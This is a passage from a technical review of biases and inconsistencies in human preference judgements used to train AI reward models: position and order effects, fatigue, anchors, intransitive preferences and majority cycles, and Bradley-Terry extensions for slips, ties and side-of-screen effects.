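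High consistency can also hide a position effect when most pairs are easy, as they may have been for Watts and colleagues, whose models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that did badly in Indian languages. A rater who picks the better response 95% of the time will name the same winner in both orders on 90.5% of pairs with no position effect, and on 89.4% with the effect in the table. The stronger evidence against a position effect is that Watts and colleagues showed each model equally often as A and as B, and the verdicts did not particularly favour either side. Individual workers could still favour opposite sides without it showing in the majority verdicts.

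For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues reported a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions. They suggested that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the order may have influenced raters. Randomizing the order would have ruled out the first explanation. If position caused the whole difference, the shift would be about 0.1 on the scale used above, a fifth of the shift in the example.

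*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time with positions randomised. This would be good evidence against an overall preference for either position if the raters saw the responses in the randomised order. But if researchers shuffled the responses after people had judged them, the figure would be near 50% whether or not the raters had such a preference. The paper's wording doesn't make clear which happened.

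Position bias may not explain the much larger apparent effect in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, where experts judged Chinese paintings rather than AI outputs. The 15 experts each made 3,060 comparisons, and their rates of choosing option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. Chance can't explain the higher rates, but the paper's account of the procedure doesn't mention randomising the sides. If the software listed good paintings before poor ones, for instance, the better painting could have been in position A more often. That would explain why all 15 experts chose A more than half the time just as well as a shared bias towards A would. The differences between experts don't settle the matter either, because the three panels judged different paintings and some experts called far more ties than others.

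People comparing spoken responses have to hear one before the other. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people either read or listen to pairs of chatbot responses and rate each response from 1 to 100. They presented the responses one after the other in both conditions and balanced the order. Participants rated the second response about 2.6 points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 4.7), and this effect did not clearly differ between text and speech.

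The 2.6-point advantage is small compared with the gaps in people's ratings, though Broukhim and colleagues call it a strong recency bias. Participants' two ratings differed by an average of 42 points for text and 28 for speech when they named a winner, and by 3 or 4 points when they called a tie. The advantage would therefore mostly affect pairs that were already close. In 23% of trials, listeners replayed the first response after hearing the second, which may have weakened the effect. Readers saw one response at a time, so the experiment didn't test the side-by-side display often used for text.

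The same experiment shows how balancing the order of responses can distort an agreement figure. Krippendorff's alpha for participants' choices was 0.01 for speech and 0.03 for text. The researchers coded each choice by its position in the order, so two people who preferred the same response counted as disagreeing if it appeared in different positions for them. With that coding, alpha would be near zero even if everybody agreed about the responses.

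Broukhim and colleagues recommend ratings over binary choices for speech, partly because, they argue, nobody can adjust a binary choice for order afterwards. That is true of a single choice, but an analyst who recorded the order can correct the average over many choices by adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model.

Chatbot Arena's votes could give a better estimate of left-right bias for text. If the site assigned sides at random, a researcher would only have to count left and right wins, preferably for each visitor separately.

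### Carry-over from earlier items

Most of the evidence on sequence effects comes from people who labelled or scored one item at a time. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalysed several such datasets to test whether a worker's answer to one item predicted their answer to the next, after controlling for expert answers or average scores.

In the task most like a comparison, workers read about two events and said which happened first. Workers who were right at least 60% of the time tended to switch answers from one item to the next. If both answers to an item were otherwise equally likely, the estimated effect implies that these workers would repeat their previous answer about 43% of the time. One possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers is due to end. Mathur and colleagues found a weaker effect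 in the same direction when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another.

Translation scores shifted the opposite way, with workers scoring a translation higher after a good one than after a bad one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation and still 0.12 when 15 workers' scores were averaged. Adding workers helped little because they all saw the translations in the same order. The researchers recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the effects differ between workers and largely cancel.

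The true size of this effect is uncertain. Good translations may have followed other good ones by chance, which would inflate the 0.12. A regression in the paper that controls for each translation's average score implies a gap of only about 0.07 for the more reliable workers. That is probably too low, because the average already contains the bias that all the workers shared. The effect shrank as workers progressed through a batch of 100, perhaps because they got used to the scale.

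Comparisons of AI responses should be less vulnerable to some of these effects. A rater who tends to alternate between left and right adds little noise when responses are assigned to sides at random. A tendency as strong as the one in the event task would reduce a 70% preference only to 69.7%. A rater who becomes more generous after a bad pair will probably think better of both responses in the next one, so much of the change cancels, as Thurstone pointed out. But an earlier pair could also change what the rater looks for. Someone who has just found an invented fact in a response may check the next pair more carefully and choose a different winner. That effect would not cancel within the pair, or across raters if they all saw the same sequence.

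The order of whole tasks can matter too. The painting experts rated every picture first and compared pairs two days later, because the researchers didn't want the comparisons to influence the ratings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the experts had already studied every painting before they compared any. If half of them had done the comparisons first, the researchers could have measured how much of the difference came from familiarity.

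### Tired or distressed raters

Fatigue may also change raters' judgments over a session. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 people who each judged a batch of 50 tweets. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive language. The researchers suggest fatigue or boredom as a possible cause, since the decline did not vary across five versions of the task in a way that pointed to another explanation.

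Even the decline is uncertain because of the study's design. Everyone who judged a batch saw it in the same order, so each of the 3,000 tweets had only one position. If milder tweets happened to come later, the share of positive labels would fall without any change in the raters. The paper's standard errors treat all 44,550 labels as independent, so they understate how easily this could happen by chance. In earlier work, members of the same team found that asking two questions about a tweet on separate screens changed the share of positive labels by five to seven points, more than the decline over 50 tweets.

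Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in average ratings over 20 pairs, although participants became faster. They attribute the speedup to practice rather than declining effort, and think sessions of up to an hour are workable. But a stable average doesn't show that people were still paying attention, because a tired rater who moved the slider at random around their usual score would produce the same average. Repeating a few early pairs at the end of the session would be a better test.

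Fatigue matters more if it changes raters' preferences than if it only makes them careless. Careless choices add noise, but if tired raters come to prefer short answers, the labels will be biased towards short answers. Giving each rater a different random order would spread this effect evenly over the pairs but would not remove it.

Some researchers suggest a broader version of the problem, in which stressful conditions or distressing material push many raters' preferences in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the shift. Their proposed audit includes five testable predictions, minimum effect sizes for a first audit and a pilot on publicly available models, but some of the predictions require data that only developers have. The idea is still a hypothesis. Evidence from finished models would be weak, because many other parts of training could produce the same patterns. Experiments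 that vary raters' breaks or the material they see would test it more directly.

### Anchors that randomising cannot remove

In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Estimates shifted towards the number even though it was plainly irrelevant.

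Rating tasks can contain anchors that look relevant to the judgement, such as the numbers on a slider or its starting position. Broukhim and colleagues hid the numbers on their slider to avoid anchoring, as the PRISM dataset had done. In the translation task, the slider started at the midpoint, which may have drawn scores towards the middle. Some anchors are deliberate. Before rating, the painting experts studied reference pictures that illustrated each level of the scale, and they could look at them again at any time. This helps people use a scale in the same way, but it also means that some of their agreement comes from the examples.

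Randomising sides removes the influence of an anchor only if the anchor is tied to a side. If the interface marks one response as the AI system's recommendation, the mark moves with that response when the sides are swapped. Suppose the mark adds 0.5 to the gap in favour of A. The rater in the earlier example then picks A 79% of the time in both layouts. The same response wins in both orders 67% of the time, up from 58%, and agreement between raters like this one rises by the same amount. The labels therefore look more reliable, even though they are a worse record of what raters would choose on their own. If the recommendation comes from an existing reward model, a successor trained on these labels will learn some of that model's preferences.

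A reference answer shown to every rater has a similar effect, because it favours whichever response resembles it. This is useful for a sum with one correct answer, but less so for a poem or a piece of advice, where a good response may look nothing like the reference. Instructions and worked examples also apply to both responses in every pair, so swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove their influence.

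There is little evidence on how strongly these anchors affect people who compare AI responses. The shift of 0.5 is an assumption made for the example, and participants in the wheel experiment guessed an unfamiliar number rather than choosing between two texts they could read.

A developer could measure the effect of an AI suggestion by hiding it from a random half of raters, or by asking raters to choose before they see it. Another method is to move the anchor from one response to the other. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes human tests with 15 pairs of outputs per instruction, each shown twice. To test for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow majority opinion, the researchers attached a biasing sentence first to one response and then to the other.

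As in a swap test, some raters will follow the sentence both times and others will go against it both times just because their judgments waver. Only the difference between those two counts is evidence that the sentence influenced the raters.

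## Whether preferences run in cycles

Researchers use the word "cycle" for three different findings. A rater who judges each pair once might pick A over B, B over C and C over A. A rater who judges each pair many times might make each of those choices most of the time. A group's majority votes might also follow this pattern.

One careless click can create a cycle in a single set of answers, and a majority's preferences can be cyclic even when no member's are. A cycle in one person's choice probabilities is better evidence that the person's own preferences are cyclic, though psychologists have argued for decades about whether even that is enough to show it.

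### Transitivity when answers vary

People don't always repeat their answers, so researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Let P(A,B) be the chance that a rater picks A over B. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A,B) ≥ 0.5 and P(B,C) ≥ 0.5, then P(A,C) ≥ 0.5

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter, requiring P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C). If a rater picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the weak condition requires the rater to pick A over C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition requires at least 70%.

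The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies strong transitivity, because the gaps between scores add up. It also fixes the third probability once the other two are known. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for each pair, and multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. A rater with those preferences who chose A over C only 60% of the time would satisfy strong transitivity but contradict the model.

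### How many cycles come from noise

Three outputs form three pairs. With two possible answers per pair, there are eight patterns of answers, and two of them are cycles. A rater who answers by coin toss therefore produces a cycle on a quarter of triples, on average.

Real but weak preferences hardly lower that figure. With the Bradley-Terry probabilities of 60%, 60% and 69%, the chances of the two cycles are

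A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 ≈ 0.11

B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.11

Noise alone can make 22% of triples cyclic, even when the rater's underlying scores rank the responses consistently. The rate falls to 7.5% if the better of two neighbouring responses wins 80% of the time, and to 2% if it wins 90% of the time. Finding that a fifth of triples are cyclic may therefore show only that the responses were close in quality.

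Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A always multiply to 1, so cycles are equally likely to run in either direction, and the model is wrong if they mostly run one way.

A rater can produce cycles that mostly run one way and still have a settled ranking. Take a rater who firmly ranks the responses A, B, C but hits the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the pair. Picking A over B, B over C and C over A takes one slip, which happens 8.1% of the time. The opposite cycle takes two slips and happens 0.9% of the time, so nine in ten of this rater's cycles run the same way. The Bradley-Terry model cannot describe this rater because it requires slips to be rarer on the pair that is furthest apart.

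### Tversky's experiments

Tversky tested whether anyone's choice probabilities would violate weak stochastic transitivity, using five gambles that he thought would produce violations. They ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step adding one twenty-fourth to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore that small difference and choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. This rule is similar to the earlier one of ignoring a single minor error.

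Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers fitted this pattern. Those eight judged every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their answers, and randomised the side on which each gamble appeared. At the end of each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

One student chose the bigger prize 75% to 85% of the time in each of the four neighbouring pairs, but only 15% of the time between the two extreme gambles. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity somewhere, always in the predicted direction, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. Slips are an unlikely explanation, because a slip rate of one in ten almost never changes the majority of 20 answers.

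Selecting the students was legitimate, since the 20 rounds of answers were new data. But because they were selected, the six-out-of-eight result doesn't show how common such people are, and Tversky said he was asking whether reliable cycles could be produced, not whether people are generally transitive. A follow-up with 36 other students gives a better idea of how common the pattern is. Thirteen of them fitted it with the original gambles, six when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and eight when the steps in the prize were smaller. Someone choosing by coin toss would meet the criterion 16% of the time, so five or six of the 36 would have met it by chance. Only the original gambles produced clearly more than that.

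In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants who had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the students who fitted the pattern, 15 out of 36, and adjusted the spacing of the applicants' scores to suit them. Each student's preference on a pair was taken as the majority of three answers, and 31% of triples were cyclic. Noise alone would have produced 20% under the best-fitting transitive probabilities, while Tversky's rule predicted 30%. None of the students had realised that their choices were circular, and some asked to see the record of their answers.

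### A person who changes their mind

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, criticised both the statistics and the logic of this work. The statistical point goes back to 1985, when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's gamble data. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and when someone's answers violate it, the closest transitive probabilities lie on the boundary of the region those inequalities define, where the usual chi-square test is not valid. With a corrected test, they found only one of Tversky's violations significant. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, over 600 publications had cited Tversky in the previous 20 years and fewer than 25 had cited the correction.

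The reanalysis didn't settle the matter. In 2005, other researchers used Bayesian methods to compare several models of the same data and sided with Tversky. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that the comparison left out the kind of model they think is right.

That model assumes that a person can want different things at different times. For example, a rater might rank three responses A > B > C when thinking about accuracy, B > C > A when thinking about tone, and C > A > B when thinking about length. If she is equally likely to be thinking about each, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her choice probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity, but her preferences are not circular at any one moment.

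Such a rater must still obey a limit, known as the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

In her case the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which equals exactly 1. Someone who picked A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each would reach 1.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings could explain. People who pass the weak test can also violate the inequality. If a rater picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, any mixture of consistent rankings would have A beating C at least 80% of the time, so a rate of 70% violates the inequality even though the rater still picks A over C most of the time.

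The sums for Tversky's student with the 15% figure exceed the limit on some triples. For the first, fourth and fifth gambles, the sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with 20 answers per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.16, so the excess could easily be due to chance. A proper test has to consider all 20 inequalities for the five gambles together.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied such a test to 107 datasets, each containing choices from many people. The choices fell outside the limits in 12 datasets. The excess was statistically significant in four, which is about the number that false positives alone would produce. They conclude that data from many studies designed to provoke cycles are consistent with transitive preferences.

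The conclusion should be no stronger than "consistent with", because a group can pass the test even if many of its members have circular preferences. Suppose a third of the group always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other two-thirds split evenly on every pair. Each of those three choices then gets 67% of the votes, and the test's sum is exactly 1. Testing a single person's answers is stricter, but someone with a fixed circular preference who picks the option they don't prefer a third of the time would also pass.

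Regenwetter and colleagues also object to forced choices. People who find two gambles equally good must still pick one, so their choice probabilities end up close to 50%, where small samples easily produce false majority cycles. The same objection applies to any preference dataset without a tie option.

### Patterns instead of averages

Michael Birnbaum has argued for a different way of testing transitivity. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, agree that weak stochastic transitivity can fail in a group whose members are all transitive. But Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a person draws a new ranking at random for every choice. An alternative is to assume that preferences stay fixed for a while, repeat each pair within that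 time to estimate how often the person answers by mistake, and then examine whole patterns of answers.

The difference matters, as a calculation for six imaginary raters shows. Each judges the three pairs once, and then judges them all again.

| Rater | A over B, B over C, C over A | That cycle in one set | Opposite cycle in one set | That cycle in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
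| Follows Bradley-Terry | 60%, 60%, 31% | 11% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Settled ranking, slips one time in ten | 90%, 90%, 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Changes mood before every choice | 67%, 67%, 67% | 30% | 4% | 9% |
| Changes mood between sets only | 67%, 67%, 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Circular preference, slips one time in ten | 90%, 90%, 90% | 73% | 0.1% | 53% |

The two moody raters have identical choice probabilities, so no analysis of averages can tell them apart, even though one never produces a cycle and the other produces one a third of the time. Repeating all three comparisons in a triple also separates noise from a circular preference far better than making them once. A settled rater who makes mistakes gives the same cycle twice on fewer than one triple in a hundred, while a rater with a circular preference does so more than half the time.

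Some of the later evidence favours real cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed lotteries that produce a cycle if people always choose the one more likely to pay more. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 dollars on average, but of the nine possible combinations of payouts for each pair, A pays more than B in five, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone following that rule would therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. With lotteries of this kind, they found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations based on random but transitive choice.

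*Risky decision making* (2016), a paper from Birnbaum's side of the debate, calls the evidence from Tversky and several later studies "not decisive". But a low rate of cycles is weak evidence that people have settled rankings. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by a random procedure will also look transitive most of the time, and even choosing by coin toss makes three out of four triples transitive on average.

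The evidence for circular preferences is therefore strongest for options designed to produce them. Tversky's gambles differed on only two attributes, one of which always rose as the other fell, and one was hard to read off the card. The effect weakened when he changed the steps between gambles. Two chatbot responses to an ordinary prompt differ in many ways at once, and these differences seldom trade off so neatly. The experiments therefore suggest that circular preferences between responses are possible, but don't show that they are common.

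### Majorities that go round in a circle

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. The moody rater's three rankings could just as well belong to three people, as in the earlier example. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and the result is called a Condorcet cycle.

How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on how rankings vary between people. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. If three raters each pick one of the six rankings at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle.

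Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With at least three raters and n responses, the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle somewhere is at least

1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes that every rater has a strict ranking of all n responses, with no ties and no cycles of their own, and that raters draw their rankings independently. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In a more general version, each response has a weight. A rater's favourite is drawn at random in proportion to the weights, the second choice is drawn in the same way from what remains, and so on down the list. The weights may differ, but they have to stay within fixed limits however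 many responses there are.

Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If the responses are split into separate groups of three, and three raters are equally likely to give any ranking, each group has a 5.6% chance of being cyclic, independently of the others. The chance that at least one group is cyclic is then 44% with 30 responses, 85% with 99 and 99.7% with 300. The overall chance of a cycle is higher, because these figures ignore triples that mix responses from different groups.

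Liu and colleagues infer that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences. That is true in the sense they define, which requires the higher score to always go to the response that most of the panel prefers. But the theorem's own assumptions limit what this means for a developer, because under them a reward model could match the choice probabilities of the whole population exactly. When rankings are drawn by weight, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the latent score, and a reward model with those scores would match the population. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population, and the theorem holds the panel size fixed while the number of responses grows.

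Real responses also differ in quality in ways that most people recognise, which makes cycles rarer. If individual raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 69%, a panel of three has a majority cycle 4.2% of the time, not far below the 5.6% for random rankings. At 90%, 90% and 99%, a cycle occurs about once in 9,000 panels. The theorem allows for differences in quality, but the weights must stay within fixed limits, so they get closer together as more responses are added. A hundred near-equal responses contain 161,700 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough for the whole set to count as having a cycle.

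Disagreement doesn't always lead to cycles. Suppose each rater has an ideal length in mind and always prefers the response closer to it. With an odd number of raters, the majority always agrees with the rater whose ideal is in the middle. That rater's ranking has no cycle, so the majority's has none, however many responses there are and however strongly raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disagreement in two datasets, so a good deal of real disagreement may not produce cycles. Cycles need raters to differ on at least two things, such as length and tone.

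A cycle may also lie below the top of the ranking, where it matters little. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Under their assumptions, the chance that such an overall winner exists approaches zero as the number of responses grows, but slowly. With three raters, the chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely. Liu and colleagues add that in practice raters usually rank only a few responses.

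### Cycles between translation systems

The translation competitions described earlier provide data on majority cycles in human judgements of machine output. A single rater's ranking can't contain a cycle, so any cycle between systems must come from pooling answers about different sentences, usually from different people.

The table of English-to-Czech contests in Bojar and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2010 results contains a cycle, which they don't discuss. CU-TECTO beat UEDIN by 44% to 36%, with the rest ties. UEDIN beat ONLINEB by 39% to 32%, and ONLINEB beat CU-TECTO by 56% to 29%. The paper gives the number of comparisons for one other pair in the table, which had 81. If these three pairs had about as many, CU-TECTO's lead over UEDIN was six or seven votes and UEDIN's over ONLINEB was five or six. Two equally good systems would produce a lead at least that large about 40% of the time,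 and reversing either result would break the cycle.

A check by Bojar and colleagues on the pair with 81 comparisons shows how fragile such leads are. CU-TECTO had beaten CU-BOJAR by 37 votes to 29. Six people, including both systems' main authors, then compared the two systems directly on the same 63 sentences. They split three to three over which system they favoured, and CU-BOJAR won overall by 125 votes to 118.

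Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, searched for cycles in 25 contests from 2010 and 2011. He ordered each pair of systems by which had won more of their comparisons. None of the eight smaller contests contained a cycle, but two of them had only two systems, which cannot form one. Of the 17 larger contests, 16 contained a cycle. Lopez calls this a strong inconsistency in the data.

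Counting cycles is a poor way to measure how disorderly a set of results is. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine 102 items in perfect order except for one reversed result, which creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart but 100 if they are the top and bottom items. Lopez used a better measure, the total of the winning margins in the results that a ranking gets wrong. For each contest he found the ranking that made this total as small as possible. Over the 25 contests these minimums added up to 396 votes, compared with 1,140 for the official scoring method. A better formula would therefore have removed nearly two-thirds of the contradictions in the official rankings.

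The messiest contest was French to English in 2010, with 24 systems, but one consistent ranking, with some systems nearly level, would explain everything Lopez found in it. His best ranking still contradicted 61 votes, and he concluded that there was no sensible way to order the systems. Those votes are spread over 24 of the 276 pairs of systems. Eleven of the 24 pairs were decided by one vote, and none by more than six. There were about 28 comparisons per pair, of which perhaps 23 had a winner. With 23 votes between two equally good systems, the margin has a standard deviation of about five, so chance could easily produce a margin of six.

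Lopez did not test his cycles against chance, and he lists several reasons why the votes are unreliable, including that there may often be too few sentences to detect a real difference between two systems. He recommends that organisers reconsider whether to publish a complete ranking. That advice is sound whether or not the cycles are real, because the order of nearly equal systems is mostly noise.

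### What a test on chatbot responses would need

Several of the best-known preference datasets cannot show whether raters' preferences between responses run in cycles. HH-RLHF and the HelpSteer datasets compare only two responses to each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. InstructGPT's raters ranked several responses together, which forces each rater's answers into a consistent order. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own prompts, so its data could only show cycles between models, with votes pooled across different people and prompts.

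To look for circular preferences, a researcher would have to show the same person all three pairings of three responses, then show them again later, with the sides randomised and enough other material in between to prevent recall. If cycles come from Bradley-Terry noise, then when a rater gives a cycle both times, the second should run in the opposite direction as often as in the same direction. If more run in the same direction, that would be evidence against the model. The test doesn't require knowing in advance how noisy the raters are.

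Suppose raters have circular preferences on 5% of triples, with slips one time in ten, and the other triples follow the 60%, 60% and 69% pattern. The second cycle would then match the first on 5% of all triples and reverse it on 2.3%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 800 triples, or just under 5,000 answers. Settled raters who slip equally often on every pair would also produce slightly more matches than reversals, so the researcher should use the repeated answers to estimate the slip rate on each pair before concluding that anyone's preferences are circular.

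## What the Bradley-Terry model does with inconsistent choices

Developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model whether the inconsistency in their data comes from slips, the layout of the screen, conflicting tastes or circular preferences, and the model treats all of it as chance. Sometimes this does little more than shrink the gaps between scores, but it can also rank two responses in the opposite order to the one most raters prefer. Statisticians have extended the model to cover most of these cases, and some of the extensions are half a century old.

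### What fitting the model does

Let logistic(x) stand for the Bradley-Terry function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that raters made:

likelihood = logistic(g1) × logistic(g2) × logistic(g3) × …

Each g is the winner's score minus the loser's in one comparison. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make this product as large as possible. In practice, software minimises its negative logarithm, so each comparison adds a loss of

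ℓ(g) = ln(1 + exp(−g))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For a given set of comparisons, the scores therefore depend only on each response's total wins, not on which opponents it beat.

Giving each item its own score works well for ranking chatbots, because each chatbot appears in many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that Chatbot Arena had over 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In the data for a reward model, a response usually appears in only one comparison. If each response had its own score, the best fit would push every winner's score towards infinity. A reward model instead computes the score from the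 text, so what it learns from one response carries over to similar ones. Sun and colleagues proved that the differences between its scores approach the true differences as the data grows, provided that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true scores vary smoothly with the network's numerical representation of the text.

They also show that the formula can hold even if no rater ever wavers, as long as raters' personal biases towards the two responses differ by amounts that follow a logistic distribution. It holds equally well if all raters share the same scores and waver in the right way, so a good fit doesn't show which explanation is correct.

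### Random errors and slips

When raters make errors of the kind the model assumes, fitting recovers the scores, apart from a constant added to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores still rank responses correctly under many other error distributions, including Thurstone's normal curve. This result requires the errors to be independent and to have the same distribution for every response.

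Slips cause more trouble because they can happen on easy pairs too. If a rater records the wrong choice with probability ε, the chance of an answer for A becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε) × logistic(sA − sB)

If raters slip on one choice in ten, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.78, a gap of 3 as 1.83, and a gap of 5 as 2.14. No gap can appear larger than 2.20, however obvious the better response is. Slips don't change the order, but they shrink larger gaps more.

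A mistaken choice on an easy pair also strongly influences the fit. When the model scores A 5 points higher than B, a choice of A adds 0.007 to the loss and a choice of B adds 5.007, over 700 times as much. A large network can reduce this loss by memorising the mistake, but it will then score a bad response highly.

Label smoothing is a common way to limit the damage. The developer treats each recorded choice as only 1 − ε certain, which changes the loss to

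(1 − ε) × ℓ(g) + ε × ℓ(−g)

With ε at 0.1, this loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, so pushing the scores further apart raises the loss. Smoothing prevents overconfidence but doesn't recover the true gaps. If one label in ten is wrong, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.78, and smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.61.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan corrected for the flips themselves in a 2024 paper on robust DPO. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the chatbot is to write it than it was before training, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to those scores. The robust version uses

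[(1 − ε) × ℓ(g) − ε × ℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels, so with enough data a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1. But the developer has to know ε, and the correction magnifies the influence of each label. At ε = 0.4, it multiplies the two terms by 3 and −2. The loss on a single label also keeps falling as the gap grows, so a network that memorises its data needs something else to limit the gap.

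Both methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and neither distinguishes mistakes from minority preferences. If 30% of raters really prefer short answers, a developer who sets ε to 0.3 will correct for those raters' choices as if they were mistakes.

### Ties

The basic model has no third answer, so an analyst must discard ties, count each as half a win for both sides, or extend the model. Rao and Kupper proposed an extension in 1967 in which a rater declares a tie when the responses seem closer than some threshold τ. With g now standing for A's score minus B's,

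P(A wins) = logistic(g − τ) and P(B wins) = logistic(−g − τ)

and the remaining probability goes to the tie. Davidson's version, from 1970, gives the tie a weight of its own:

P(A wins) = exp(sA) / [exp(sA) + exp(sB) + ν × exp((sA + sB) / 2)]

P(tie) has the same denominator, and its numerator is the term containing ν. A larger ν makes ties more likely. In both models, ties are most likely when the scores are equal.

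The models have different implications for the usual shortcuts. Suppose equally good responses tie 65% of the time, and A is better than B by 1.

| | Davidson | Rao and Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 28% | 37% |
| Tie | 62% | 56% |
| B wins | 10% | 7% |
| Fitted gap if the analyst discards ties | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Fitted gap if a tie counts as half a win | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Discarding ties does not distort the estimated gap in strength between two responses if raters follow Davidson's model, but it exaggerates the gap if they follow Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win for each response makes the gap look smaller than it is under either model. An analyst can fit both models and see which better predicts how the tie rate changes with the gap.

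In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 chatbots after conversations of several turns. Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. A safety ranking from this data is therefore based on far fewer decisive votes than the overall ranking, even with the same number of participants. The researchers used a hierarchical version of Davidson's model, which estimates scores for different demographic groups together, so that estimates for small groups also draw on data from the rest. They then weighted the results to match the census.

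### The side of the screen

Davidson and Beaver added a term for the order of presentation in 1977. If δ is the advantage of being on the left, then

P(A beats B) = logistic(sA − sB + δ) when A is on the left

P(A beats B) = logistic(sA − sB − δ) when A is on the right

The same term can represent home advantage in sport. A δ of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the response on the left by 1.65, whatever the two responses are. An analyst estimates δ along with the scores, then leaves it out when ranking the responses.

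When the sides are random, omitting the order term changes the estimated gap only slightly. In the earlier example, a rater with a true gap of 0.85 and a δ of 0.5 picked A 69% of the time on average. A model without the order term would estimate the gap as 0.80. But if A always appears on the left, we can estimate only the sum of the gap and δ, however much data we collect.

A single δ also misses order effects that cancel out across raters, as when some favor the first output and others favor the second. Fitting a separate δ for each rater solves this, as long as each has judged enough pairs.

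### Raters who differ in reliability

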